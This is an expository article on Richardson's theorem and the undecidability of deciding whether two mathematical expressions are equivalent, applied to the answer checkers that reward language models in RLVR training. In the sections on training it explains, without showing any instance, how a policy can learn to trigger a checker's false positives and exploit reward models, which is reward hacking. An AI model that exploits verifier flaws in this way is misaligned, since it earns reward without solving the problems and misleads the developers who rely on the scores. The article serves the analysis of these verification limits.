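# Undecidability of Expression Equivalence and the Limits of Symbolic Math Answer Checkers

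## What an answer checker has to decide

A mathematical answer checker is a program that compares a submitted answer with a stored reference answer and returns a verdict, usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Homework systems use such programs to mark students' work. Developers of large language models use them to score models on mathematics benchmarks and to supply the reward when training models to solve mathematical problems. Papers on training usually call the checker a "verifier".

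Richardson's theorem, which Daniel Richardson proved in 1968, implies that no program can correctly decide, for every pair of expressions made from ordinary functions such as sine and absolute value, whether the two are equal. The theorem doesn't show how many of a checker's actual mistakes come from this limit, since a checker can also fail on a stray full stop. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) describes the usual design, in which the program extracts part of the model's text, normalises it and compares the result with the reference, and each step can go wrong.

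### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to compute the reward, so nobody has to grade the outputs by hand. The language model being trained is called the policy, and here we can treat it as a source of sampled answers.

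The Chinese company DeepSeek did much to make the method popular. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, reports a run in which the policy wrote 16 outputs for each question. For mathematics problems it had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule could find it and check it. (A second reward, for setting out the reasoning between given tags, did not depend on the answer.) The algorithm then compared each output with the others for the same question. If the outputs have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

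$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced this group-relative formula to save memory and computation: an earlier algorithm needed a second model, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect, and the group's average does that job for free. Their rewards still came from a trained reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* used fixed rules for reasoning tasks instead, because its developers had found that policies learn to exploit trained reward models in large runs.

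Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are right and the checker makes no mistakes. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the checker instead rejects one of the right answers because the policy wrote it in an unusual form (a false negative), that answer's advantage falls to about −0.48, and training makes it less likely, along with the wrong ones. If the checker accepts all four right answers and one wrong one (a false positive), all five, including the wrong one, have an advantage of about 1.48.

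Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of checker errors, that the algorithm learns nothing from a group when all 16 rewards are the same. Even a perfect checker gives identical rewards when a question is far too easy or too hard for the policy.

### Expressions and their values

The simplest checker compares two answers character by character. If the reference answer is 1/2 and the policy writes 0.5, 2/4, or sin 30°, this checker rejects the answer even though it equals 1/2.

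A developer can repair these cases by having the program turn decimals into fractions, cancel common factors and look up the sine of familiar angles. But each repair covers one way of rewriting a number, and there are infinitely many ways to write one half, including log₄ 2 and sin² x + cos² x − 1/2, which equals one half for every x. Checkers in common use differ widely in how many equivalent forms they accept. When Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, four widely used checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers.

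An expression is a finite piece of notation that combines numbers, variables, operations such as addition, and named functions such as sine, according to fixed rules. An expression with variables defines a function, while one without variables stands for a number if it has a value. Two expressions are equivalent if they have the same value or define the same function on the stated domain, even if they are written differently.

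Whether two expressions are equivalent depends on the domain. For example, √(x²) and x are equivalent for x ≥ 0 but not over all real numbers, because at x = −3 the first equals 3 and the second equals −3. A person who reads the problem usually knows the intended domain, but a checker that receives only the two answers has to assume one.

Teachers may also require more than equivalence from a right answer. One who asks for a fraction in lowest terms may mark 2/4 wrong, and a student asked to expand (x + 1)² cannot just copy it out. Davenport observes in *A Comparison of Equality in Computer Algebra and Correctness in Mathematical Pedagogy* that deciding when an answer is "right" has been a problem for the use of computers in mathematics ever since they were introduced. In what follows, a wrong answer is one that is not equivalent to the reference answer. This definition leaves out requirements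 of form, which a checker can usually test by inspecting the text.

### From equality to a zero test

Computer algebra systems are programs that manipulate formulas exactly instead of rounding them to decimals. Many answer checkers rely on SymPy, a free computer algebra library for the Python programming language. SymPy's double equals sign tests whether two expressions have the same structure, though newcomers often expect it to test equivalence. The SymPy documentation page *Gotchas and Pitfalls* gives the example of (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, for which the comparison returns False.

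To fix this, the program can simplify a − b and check whether the result is 0, since two expressions a and b are equivalent exactly when their difference is zero everywhere on the domain. Meurer, in *what does Equal and == do in sympy*, recommended this to a user on SymPy's mailing list. His example was x(y + z) and xy + xz, for which the structural comparison fails but the difference simplifies to 0. The documentation does the same with sin 2x − 2 sin x cos x. For the earlier problem, the checker would simplify sin 30° − 1/2.

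A zero test is a procedure for determining whether an expression is identically zero. As long as the expressions allow subtraction, a program that solves either zero testing or equivalence can solve the other. It can check whether two expressions are equivalent by testing whether their difference is zero, and it can check whether an expression E is zero by testing whether E is equivalent to 0. An answer made up of several expressions, such as a pair of coordinates, needs several comparisons of the same form.

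Programs often test whether an expression is zero by simplifying it, but zero testing and simplification are different tasks. Richard Fateman (2018) distinguished them in a mailing-list discussion of computer algebra. Simplification looks for the least complicated expression equivalent to a given one, for instance the one with the fewest characters. A zero test only has to return yes or no, which is easier, and it can use shortcuts such as evaluating the difference at random points. If SymPy simplifies the difference between two answers to 0, and its rewriting rules are correct on the domain, then the answers are equivalent. If it returns anything else, the answers may differ, or the simplifier may have missed the right sequence of steps.

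Davenport (2002), in *Equality in computer algebra and beyond*, remarks that mathematicians tend to regard equality as trivial, and that computers force them to look at it more closely. A mathematician who writes a = b is asserting that the two are equal, but an answer checker has to determine whether they are, using a method fixed in advance, for any pair of answers.

### What "undecidable" means

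In *Undecidable Problems*, a survey of examples from across mathematics, Poonen (2012) defines a family of yes-or-no questions as undecidable if no algorithm stops with the correct answer on every question in the family. The algorithm can be any computer program, with no limit on memory or running time, so a faster machine does not help.

The definition applies only to families of questions. Poonen points out that a single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable in this sense, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. We may not know which one does. A finite list of questions cannot be undecidable either, because a program could contain a table of the correct answers. So the word "undecidable" can describe the task of comparing all the pairs of answers in some infinite class, but not the task of comparing one particular pair, however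 hard that is.

The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on its input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is undecidable. However, a program can list all the programs that stop. It works in rounds, running the first N programs for N steps in round N and printing the numbers of those that have stopped. Left running forever, it prints the number of every program that stops and no others. Poonen calls a set listable if some program can print exactly its members like this; older texts say "recursively enumerable". Every member of a listable set eventually appears, but someone waiting for a number that has not yet appeared may never learn whether it will. Membership is undecidable for some listable sets, and the proof of Richardson's theorem uses such a set.

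### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is sound if it accepts only answers equivalent to the reference (no false positives), and complete if it accepts every such answer (no false negatives).

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A checker that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. Neither is useful for training, because every output in a group gets the same reward and every advantage is zero. A checker that is both sound and complete accepts exactly the equivalent pairs. If it also always stops with a verdict of 0 or 1 on any two expressions in a class, it decides equivalence for that class, so no such checker exists where equivalence is undecidable.

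Equivalence can be undecidable even for expressions built from familiar functions. Poonen applies this to automatic homework graders, which sometimes need to decide whether two expressions define the same function. Let f be a function of one variable x, written with integers, x, addition, multiplication and sine. Then |f(x)| and f(x) are the same function exactly when f is never negative. No program can decide, for all such f, whether f is ever negative, so none can decide whether the two expressions are equivalent. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, gives Richardson's result as a zero test. For expressions E in a suitable class, it is undecidable whether E = 0.

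The claim does not apply to a checker that fails any one of its three conditions. Such a checker may accept some wrong answers, reject some right ones, or sometimes return no verdict. Computer algebra systems openly do the last of these. According to Wolfram's documentation for Mathematica, the function Equal returns True or False when it can determine which is correct and otherwise leaves the expression unchanged. SymPy's *Development Tips* describe a method, equals, that returns None when it cannot decide. But the training algorithm requires a number for each output. If the developer scores "cannot decide" as 0, some right answers may go unrewarded, and if the score is 1, some wrong answers may be rewarded.

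### Equality, detection and reward

Three questions about a pair of answers are easy to confuse: whether the answers are equivalent, whether the checker can determine this, and whether the policy benefits when the checker is wrong.

Whether two expressions are equivalent is a mathematical fact that does not depend on the software used to check them. If the reference answer is 1/2, sin 30° is correct even if every checker rejects it.

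A checker's ability to establish whether two expressions are equivalent depends on the program. When it fails, undecidability is only one possible reason. The checker may also have run out of time on a comparison that a longer run would have settled, or it may have been unable to read the notation. A checker that compares characters rejects sin 30° when the expected answer is 1/2, although comparing the two numbers poses no theoretical difficulty.

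How much a policy gains from a checker's false positives depends on what the policy writes. Suppose a checker rounds both answers to two decimal places. If the reference is 1/3, it accepts 0.33, which is wrong. If the policy often gives rounded decimals, training rewards them and they become more common. If it always gives exact fractions, the same flaw may never affect a reward. A trigger is a property of a wrong answer that makes the checker accept it. A false positive is reachable if the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi call such errors "exploitable". Richardson's theorem guarantees that a checker that always returns a verdict makes mistakes somewhere in a rich enough class of expressions, but it doesn't establish whether any policy would ever write those expressions.

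This dependence on the policy also makes errors matter more in training than in a one-off test. On a benchmark, the checker grades a fixed set of outputs once. If it errs on 2 answers in 100, the reported score is off by at most 2 points, and the model doesn't change. The main run described in *DeepSeek-R1* had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 outputs per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rewarded outputs across mathematics, code and logic. Every step changed the policy, which changed the answers the checker would have to compare next.

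*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic checker errors. Random errors affect right answers, or wrong ones, at a fixed rate throughout training, whatever else the output contains. Systematic errors depend on the question and on what the policy wrote, for example on the answer's format or its distance from the reference. The policy can learn to avoid formats that the checker wrongly rejects and to produce patterns that trigger a wrong acceptance, with effects on training that range from delay to collapse. A developer who measures a checker's error rate on the policy's outputs before training therefore cannot assume that the rate will be the same a few hundred steps later.

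## How Richardson's theorem is proved

Richardson's theorem concerns expressions in one real variable x. The class, as MathWorld lists it, contains the rational numbers, π, ln 2, x, and everything that can be built from these by repeatedly adding, subtracting, multiplying, and applying the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. For example, |sin(πx)| − 3e^(x sin x) belongs to the class. The theorem states that no program can decide, for every expression E in the class, whether E(x) = 0 for all real x.

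The class contains no division, and its only logarithm is the constant ln 2, so every expression in it has a value at every real x. The difficulty therefore does not come from undefined values or unclear domains.

The proof uses the absolute value only at the end. In *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975*, a history of computer algebra, Corless, Norman and colleagues (2025) explain that it is undecidable whether an expression takes negative values even without the absolute value, and that adding the absolute value makes the zero test undecidable too.

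The proof is a reduction. It translates each case of a problem that no program can solve into a zero test, so a program for zero testing would also solve that problem. Poonen sketches a modern version, which is simpler than Richardson's because it can use a theorem from 1970. This version turns a question about a computer program into one about a polynomial, then replaces the polynomial with a function of real variables.

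### Equations in whole numbers

The tenth of the 23 problems David Hilbert published in 1900 asked for a method of deciding whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients, in any number of unknowns, has a solution in integers. A program can try all combinations of integers, and if a solution exists it will eventually find one. If there is none, the search never ends, and a long search without success proves very little. For example, x² = 61y² + 1 has an obvious solution at y = 0, but the next value of y that works is 226,153,980.

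The negative answer to Hilbert's question comes from studying families of equations. Let p(a, x₁, …, xₙ) be a polynomial with integer coefficients, where a is a fixed integer and x₁, …, xₙ are the unknowns. Mathematicians call a set of integers diophantine if, for some such p, it consists of exactly those values of a for which p = 0 has an integer solution. For example, the set of perfect squares {0, 1, 4, 9, …} is diophantine because x² − a = 0 has an integer solution exactly when a is a perfect square.

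Every diophantine set is listable, because a program can try all combinations of a and the unknowns and print a whenever p equals 0. Martin Davis conjectured in 1953 that, conversely, every listable set is diophantine. In 1961 Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved this for equations that may also contain exponentials. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 by showing how to express exponentiation using only polynomial equations.

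The set of programs that stop is listable, but no program can decide whether a given program belongs to it. By Matiyasevich's theorem, there is a polynomial p for which p(a, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has an integer solution exactly when program number a stops. A method for solving Hilbert's tenth problem would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

A single polynomial is enough for this. Its form and number of unknowns stay fixed, and only the integer a changes from one case to the next. The same is true of the expressions the rest of the proof builds from it.

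### Making real variables behave like integers

The unknowns in Hilbert's problem are integers, but the x in an expression such as sin 2x ranges over all real numbers. Polynomials alone cannot restrict real variables to integers, because, as Poonen recounts, Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides whether polynomial equations have real solutions. The sine function can, since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer.

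Moses (1971), in *Algebraic Simplification*, a survey for builders of computer algebra systems, gives the idea in its shortest form. Consider the equation

$$p(a, x_1, \dots, x_n)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sin^2(\pi x_i) = 0$$

with real unknowns. A sum of squares is zero only if every square in it is zero. The sine terms force each xᵢ to be an integer, and the first term forces p to be zero, so the real solutions of this equation are exactly the integer solutions of p = 0.

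The left-hand side never goes below zero, however, and at a solution it only touches zero. A later step of the proof can reach points only approximately, and a near miss would then turn a zero into a small positive number. Poonen uses a function that leaves more room:

$$L_a(x_1,\dots,x_n) = -2 + 4\,p(a,x_1,\dots,x_n)^2 + G(a,x_1,\dots,x_n)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sin^2(\pi x_i)$$

G is another polynomial with integer coefficients, and it takes only positive values. At an integer solution of p = 0, p and all the sines are zero, so the function equals −2. At any other point with integer coordinates, p is a nonzero integer, so 4p² is at least 4 and the function is at least 2. At a point with a non-integer coordinate, p may be zero, but at least one sine term is positive, and G must multiply the sine terms by enough to keep the function above 1.

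If G works as intended, either p = 0 has an integer solution and L_a falls to −2, or it has none and L_a stays above 1 everywhere.

### A small example

Take p = x² − a, with a single unknown, and set G = 100. The function is then

$$L_a(x) = -2 + 4(x^2 - a)^2 + 100\sin^2(\pi x)$$

and an integer solution exists when a is a perfect square. The table gives some values for a = 4, which is a square, and a = 2, which is not.

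| x | L₄(x) | L₂(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 14 |
| 1 | 34 | 2 |
| √2 ≈ 1.414 | 106.9 | 90.9 |
| 1.5 | 110.25 | 98.25 |
| 2 | −2 | 14 |

For a = 4, the function reaches −2 at x = 2 and x = −2. For a = 2, the polynomial x² − 2 is zero at √2, but √2 is far from any integer, so the sine term raises the function to about 91 there. The lowest value of L₂ is about 1.94, very close to x = 1 and x = −1.

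The construction would fail with G = 1, because the sine term at √2 would add only 0.93 and L₂ would drop to about −1.07 even though 2 is not a perfect square.

Even G = 100 is not enough for larger values of a. For example, 257 is not a square, but its square root is about 16.03, close enough to 16 that sin²(πx) is less than 0.01 there. With G = 100, L₂₅₇ falls to about −1.04 at that point, wrongly indicating an integer solution. No constant works for every a, because the square roots of numbers just above a perfect square get closer to integers as the numbers grow, so G has to grow with the variables.

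G must be large enough that L_a can fall to 1 or below only very close to an integer solution. Suppose that L_a is 1 or less at some point. Then 4p² and the sine term add up to at most 3, and neither is negative, so p lies between −0.87 and 0.87 and the sum of the squared sines is at most 3/G. If G is large, every coordinate must then be very close to an integer. If G is also large enough compared with the steepness of p in that region, moving from the point to these nearby integers changes p by less than 0.13, so its new value still lies strictly between −1 and 1. Since p has integer coefficients, its value at integers is an integer, so it must be 0.

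A polynomial's steepness is bounded by another polynomial, so a program can compute a suitable G from p. In the small example, G = 300(x² + 1) works for every a.

This example only illustrates the mechanism. It is decidable, because a program can determine whether L_a is ever negative by checking whether a is a perfect square. Undecidability comes from substituting the polynomial that Matiyasevich's theorem provides for the halting problem, which has several unknowns and for which no such check exists.

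### Folding several variables into one

So far the function may have many variables, while Richardson's class has only one. The next step replaces the variables x₁, …, xₙ with n functions of a single variable x, chosen so that together they come as close as we like to every combination of real values. Poonen uses

$$h(x) = (x\sin x,\; x\sin x^3,\; \dots,\; x\sin x^{2n-1})$$

which Jan Denef and Leonard Lipshitz had used earlier as a simplification of Richardson's own choice.

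The two-variable case shows why this works. Suppose we want x sin x to be close to 2 and x sin x³ to be close to 3. At x ≈ 100.551, x sin x equals 2. If x then increases by about 0.0002, x³ grows by about 2π, so sin x³ runs through a complete cycle and x sin x³ takes every value between roughly −100 and 100, including 3. Over the same interval, x sin x changes by only about 0.02. So at some point in the interval, x sin x³ is exactly 3 and x sin x is within about 0.02 of 2. Starting from a larger x makes the error smaller. A third function, x sin x⁵, oscillates so much faster that the same adjustment works for it with little effect on the first two.

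The curve h(x) therefore comes arbitrarily close to every point, although it may not pass through the one we want. Let F_a(x) = L_a(h(x)), so that x sin x replaces x₁ in L_a, x sin x³ replaces x₂, and so on. If L_a is above 1 everywhere, so is F_a. If L_a equals −2 at some integer point, then by continuity it is below −1 in a small region around that point. The curve enters this region, and F_a is below −1 there, so the two cases remain distinct even if the curve misses the integer point itself.

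Richardson's original version does the same thing with codes. *On the impossibility of using analogue machines to calculate non-computable functions* (2023) describes how he represents a list of k real numbers by a single real number t and defines k decoding functions, all within his class, to recover them.

For whole numbers, the folding can be exact. *Undecidability, Chaos and Universality in Arithmetic Terms* (2026) codes a pair x, y of non-negative integers as 2ˣ(2y + 1) − 1, so the pair 1, 2 becomes 9. Decoding 9 means adding 1 and then dividing by 2 until the result is odd. One division gives 5, so x = 1 and 2y + 1 = 5, which gives y = 2. The paper combines codes of this kind with Hilbert's tenth problem to show that equality is undecidable for "arithmetic terms", which are formulas for whole numbers that use operations such as powers and rounded-down division.

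### From sign to equality

The steps so far give a function F_a of one real variable for each a, and no program can decide, given a, whether F_a is ever negative. Taking the absolute value turns this into a question about equality, since |F_a| and F_a are the same function exactly when F_a is never negative.

In terms of a zero test, let

$$E_a(x) = |F_a(x)| - F_a(x)$$

and suppose that some program could always decide whether E_a is identically zero. To find out whether program number a stops, we would write down E_a, which is a mechanical task, and run the zero test on it. If E_a is identically zero, then F_a is never negative, the polynomial equation has no integer solution, and program a runs forever. If E_a is not identically zero, program a stops. The zero test would thus solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

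The small example has only one variable, so it needs no folding. For a = 4, the difference |L₄(x)| − L₄(x) equals 4 at x = 2, and for a = 2 the corresponding difference is 0 at every x.

### What Richardson had to work with

Richardson wrote before Matiyasevich. Moses lists a doctoral dissertation of 1966 at the University of Bristol, followed by the journal article of 1968, and at both dates Hilbert's tenth problem was still open. What Richardson could use was the 1961 theorem of Davis, Putnam and Robinson. As Laczkovich (2025), in *Schanuel's conjecture and the roots of elementary functions*, explains, it provides a polynomial P for which no program can decide, given a positive integer y, whether

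$$P(y, x_1, \dots, x_n, 2^{x_1}, \dots, 2^{x_n}) = 0$$

has a solution in positive integers.

This is why Richardson's class includes the exponential function and the constant ln 2. The powers of 2 in the equation have to become functions of a real variable, and 2ˣ equals e^(x ln 2). Neither was necessary once Matiyasevich had shown that ordinary polynomials are enough. The modern proof above uses only integers, π, x, sine and, in its last step, the absolute value.

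### The dispute over the absolute value

People objected to that last step. Corless and colleagues, citing Joel Moses, report that the result was "a bit controversial" at the time because Richardson had included the absolute value among the permitted functions.

Moses set out the objection in 1971. Many algorithms for manipulating formulas rely on the rule that if a product is zero, one of its factors is zero, and the absolute value breaks this rule. The product (x + |x|)(x − |x|) equals x² − x², which is zero for every x, but neither factor is identically zero, since the first is positive for positive x and the second is negative for negative x. Mathematicians call such factors zero divisors. Moses thought the absolute value itself might cause the unsolvability, and that designers should take great care before adding functions that are not "natural". Moses used "natural" to mean solutions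 of differential equations, such as sine and the exponential. Moses was also optimistic because Richardson had found a zero test for a class of exponentials and logarithms, provided that one can recognise when a constant is zero.

The objection does identify the step the theorem depends on. The expression E_a is the kind of factor Moses describes, because the product of |F_a| − F_a and |F_a| + F_a is always zero, and by the theorem no program can decide in general whether the first factor is identically zero. Without the absolute value, the proof still shows that questions about sign are undecidable, but it no longer applies to equality.

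The absolute value is hard to keep out of a class of everyday functions, though. Since √(x²) = |x|, a class that allows square roots of squares already contains it. Inverse trigonometric functions also introduce it. Laczkovich's *Elementary functions*, the summary of a talk, states that it is undecidable whether an elementary function is identically zero, "at least if arcsin x counts as an elementary function".

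A short calculation shows how the arcsine can stand in for the absolute value. For any y between −π and π,

$$\frac{\pi}{2} - \arcsin(\cos y) = |y|$$

F_a can take very large values, so to apply this to F_a, we first divide it by 1 + F_a². The quotient lies between −1/2 and 1/2 and has the same sign as F_a. Substituting the quotient for y gives an expression with no absolute value sign that equals the quotient everywhere exactly when F_a is never negative. Avoiding the theorem by banning the absolute value therefore requires banning some functions from school trigonometry as well.

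### Simplification

In computer algebra, "simplified" is a vague word because the best form of an expression depends on what someone wants to do with it. *On Canonical Forms and Simplification* (Caviness, 1970) proposed a precise alternative, the canonical form. A program that computes canonical forms rewrites any two equivalent expressions as the same string of symbols. Following Richardson, Caviness showed that no program can compute canonical forms for sufficiently rich classes of expressions. Such a program could test whether an expression E is zero by comparing the canonical forms of E and 0, but that problem is undecidable for these classes.

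A less ambitious program would rewrite every expression equivalent to zero as 0, but could leave other equivalent expressions looking different. Its output is called a normal form. No such program exists for the same classes, because it could be used to test whether any expression in them is equivalent to zero.

In principle the two tasks are equally hard. Given a zero test, a program could go through all expressions in a fixed order and return the first one equivalent to its input as the canonical form. Moses calls a canonical simplifier built from a zero test in this general way "utterly inefficient", and adds that the simplified form of 1 might look quite different from "1".

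Caviness also showed that, if a conjecture in number theory is true, canonical forms do exist for a large part of the classes that have none as a whole. Half a century later, Corless and colleagues wrote that because some simplification problems are undecidable, computer algebra systems must sometimes rely on heuristics, with "a forest of difficulties even today".

### Zeros and integrals

The gap in the values of F_a also implies that no program can decide whether such a function has a real root. If F_a is above 1 everywhere, it has no root. Otherwise it takes values both below −1 and above 1, and since it is continuous, it must cross zero. Wang (1974), in *The undecidability of the existence of zeros of real elementary functions*, proved this undecidability for functions built from 1, π, x and sine, without the exponential function or ln 2. The result needs no absolute value, so the 1971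 objection does not apply to it. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* uses the results of Richardson and Wang to find undecidable problems in elementary physics.

Wang also treated the convergence of integrals. Poonen gives the example

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{dx}{(x^2+1)\,F_a(x)^2}$$

If F_a is always above 1, the integrand is smaller than 1/(x² + 1), whose integral is π, so the integral converges. If F_a has a root r, the integrand grows at least as fast as a multiple of 1/(x − r)² near r, so the integral diverges. Deciding whether the integral converges therefore means deciding whether F_a has a root.

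Richardson's own article contains a theorem about finding integrals as formulas. Joseph Liouville had shown in the nineteenth century that no elementary formula has the derivative e^(x²). The absolute value makes it possible to build a switch,

$$\sigma(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|x| - |x-1| + 1\right)$$

which is 0 for x ≤ 0, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 from then on. Now consider the integral of σ(−F_a(x)) · e^(x²). If F_a is always above 1, the switch is off everywhere, and the integral is simply a constant. If F_a falls below −1 somewhere, the switch is fully on throughout some interval, where the task is to integrate e^(x²) itself. No program can decide which of the two cases holds, so none can decide whether the integral has an elementary formula.

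### Removing π

After 1974 the theorem still relied on the constant π, which the proof needs to make sin(πx) vanish at the integers. Laczkovich (2003), in *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions*, showed that the undecidability does not come from mixing integers with a transcendental number. The result covers functions that are sums and products of integers, x, sin xⁿ and sin(x · sin xⁿ), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It is undecidable whether such a function has a root, and also whether it ever takes a positive value. The result also limits how deeply sines may be nested, which earlier versions did not.

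This is the smallest class for which anyone has proved undecidability of this kind, and Laczkovich considers it not very far from the smallest possible. Without the nested functions sin(x · sin xⁿ), a program can decide whether a function in the class has a root in a given interval with rational endpoints, even if the class also includes the cosines cos xⁿ. This result assumes Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials.

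Even without nesting, whether a simple-looking function has a root can depend on number theory. Laczkovich gives the example 2 + cos x + cos x². A cosine is never less than −1, so the function is zero only where both cosines equal −1. Both x and x² would then have to be odd multiples of π, say x = (2k + 1)π and x² = (2n + 1)π. Squaring the first equation and comparing it with the second gives π = (2n + 1)/(2k + 1)², which is impossible because π is irrational, so the function has no root.

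## What the theorem rules out for any checker

By Richardson's theorem, no program correctly decides every zero test in the class. Given enough time, a program can always detect that two expressions differ, but no method can prove that they are equal in every case where they are.

### Finding a difference

One value of x is enough to show that sin 2x and 2 sin x are different functions. At x = 1, the first is about 0.91 and the second about 1.68. Given any pair of expressions in Richardson's class, a program can search for such a value. All the functions in the class are continuous, so if two of them differ anywhere, they differ throughout some interval. Every interval contains rational numbers, so the program only has to try rational values of x, which it can list one by one.

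At each point the program needs guaranteed error bounds. With interval arithmetic, it computes a lower and an upper bound for the true value and uses more digits to bring them closer together. *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (Collins, Geretti and colleagues, 2023) describes a software library that works this way. If one number lies between 3.140 and 3.143 and another between 3.142 and 3.144, either could be the larger, so the program has to compute more digits. When the interval for their difference no longer contains 0, the program has proved that the two values are unequal.

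Nobody can say in advance how many digits it will take to tell two numbers apart. *Calcium* (Johansson, 2020), a paper on a library for exact calculation, gives the example of e^(π√163) and the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744. They differ by less than 10⁻¹², so an ordinary calculation with 16 significant digits cannot separate them.

If the two values are equal, the program will compute digits forever, so it must not wait at any one point. Instead, it can work in rounds, evaluating both functions at the first N rational points to N digits in round N. If the functions differ, the program will find a difference in some round. A program can search all pairs of expressions in the same staggered way and print every non-equivalent pair, which means the non-identities are listable.

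### Why unlimited time does not help

Suppose a program could list the identities too. To compare two expressions, we could then run both listing programs side by side and wait for the pair to appear. It would have to appear on one list or the other, so we would always get the right verdict. This contradicts Richardson's theorem, so no program can list the identities.

The theorem applies however long the checker may run. A checker could display "equal" from the start, keep searching for a difference, and change its display to "different" if it finds one. Its final verdict would be correct for every pair of expressions, but someone who still sees "equal" after a year cannot know whether that verdict is final.

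*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a hierarchy of problems with a level for this situation, where a program's successive answers approach the truth from one side. The verdict "different" is never wrong, which is useful to a mathematician looking for counterexamples, but a training algorithm needs a reward for every output before its next step.

### Identities without proofs

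A checker could search for a proof that the two answers are equal instead of trying values of x, just as mathematicians prove that sin² x + cos² x = 1. But this also fails for some identities.

A program can check whether a text is a valid proof in a formal proof system, so it can go through all possible texts and print every identity the system proves. If a sound system, meaning one that proves only true identities, also proved every true identity, this program would list exactly the true identities, which is impossible. Every sound system therefore leaves some true identities unproved.

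Poonen shows that infinitely many identities must go unproved, since a program could store a finite number of exceptions in a table. One of these identities can be computed from the program that generates the axioms. Adding it as an axiom gives a new system with unproved identities of its own.

This applies even to ZFC, the axioms of set theory that most of modern mathematics rests on. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) describes a machine Z that runs forever exactly when ZFC is consistent. In outline, it works through the theorems of ZFC and stops if it finds a contradiction. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (Tachikawa, 2022) reports that the machine has 7,910 internal states, and uses the same idea to construct a physical theory whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle.

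Let E_Z be the expression that encodes this machine, built in the same way as E_a in the proof of Richardson's theorem. E_Z is identically zero exactly when Z never stops, that is, when ZFC is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, E_Z = 0 is a true identity with no proof in ZFC. Most mathematicians would still accept 0 as the right answer because they believe, without a proof in ZFC, that ZFC is consistent.

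### A wrong verdict from every checker

For any checker C that always stops, we can construct a particular expression on which it gives a wrong verdict.

Let M be a program that does the following. It writes down E_M, the expression that encodes M itself, and runs C to compare E_M with 0. If C accepts the two as equal, M stops. If C rejects them, M enters an endless loop. Since E_M is identically zero exactly when M never stops, there are two possibilities:

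- If C accepts, M stops, so E_M is not identically zero, and C has accepted a wrong answer.
- If C rejects, M runs forever, so E_M is identically zero, and C has rejected a right answer.

The construction assumes only that C is a program that always stops with a verdict. C may contain a simplifier, a time limit counted in steps, or a language model with fixed weights. A developer who discovers E_M can add a special rule for it, but the repaired checker is a different program, so it has a different failing expression. A checker that combines the verdicts of several others also has a failing expression.

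Random choices don't help either. If C tosses coins, M can work through every outcome of the tosses and stop if at least half of them lead C to accept. C then gives the wrong verdict on E_M with probability at least one half.

For example, suppose C evaluates the difference at x = 1, 2, …, 100 and accepts if it gets 0 every time. E_M is built from a function F_M that falls below 1 only where the quantities x sin x, x sin x³ and so on are all very close to an integer solution of a polynomial equation. None of these quantities exceeds x in absolute value. If M stops, the solution encodes M's whole run, including the work of C, so it contains integers far larger than 100. So at all 100 points, F_M is above 1 and E_M is exactly 0. C accepts, M stops, and E_M is nonzero at some much larger x.

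### How a program can refer to itself

M has to write down an expression that depends on its own number, which in turn depends on its text. Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem shows that a program can always be written so that it reconstructs its own text, so we don't have to finish M before we can start writing it.

A program stored as a text file is a string of zeros and ones, which we can read as a number in binary. This gives every program a number. Now consider these instructions, which use a stored text called D:

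1. Form a new text, consisting of the words "Let D be", then D in quotation marks, then D again without quotation marks.
2. Treat the new text as a program, work out its number m, and write down E_m.
3. Run C to compare E_m with 0.
4. Stop if C accepts, and loop forever if C rejects.

These instructions are complete whatever D is. They are also a text, so we can choose them as D. The program M then consists of "Let D be", the four instructions in quotation marks, and the four instructions again. When M carries out step 1, it forms its own text, so m is M's number and E_m is E_M.

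*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) derives the undecidability of the halting problem from that of Hilbert's tenth problem, without self-reference. However, it takes the undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem from earlier work, which itself started from the halting problem. For checkers, self-reference has the advantage of producing a specific expression on which each one fails.

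### Fixing the reference answer

In training, the reference answers come from a fixed set of problems, so a checker never has to compare two arbitrary expressions. Building a separate checker for each reference answer might therefore seem to avoid the theorem.

Restricting the reference answers does not work, because the submitted answers are still unrestricted. Let R be any reference answer in the class, say x² + 1. The program M writes down E_M + R and runs C to compare it with R. The two expressions differ by E_M, so the earlier argument still applies. If C accepts E_M + R, M stops, which makes the answer wrong. If C rejects it, M never stops, which makes the answer right. So a checker must fail on some submitted answer even if its only reference answer is x² + 1.

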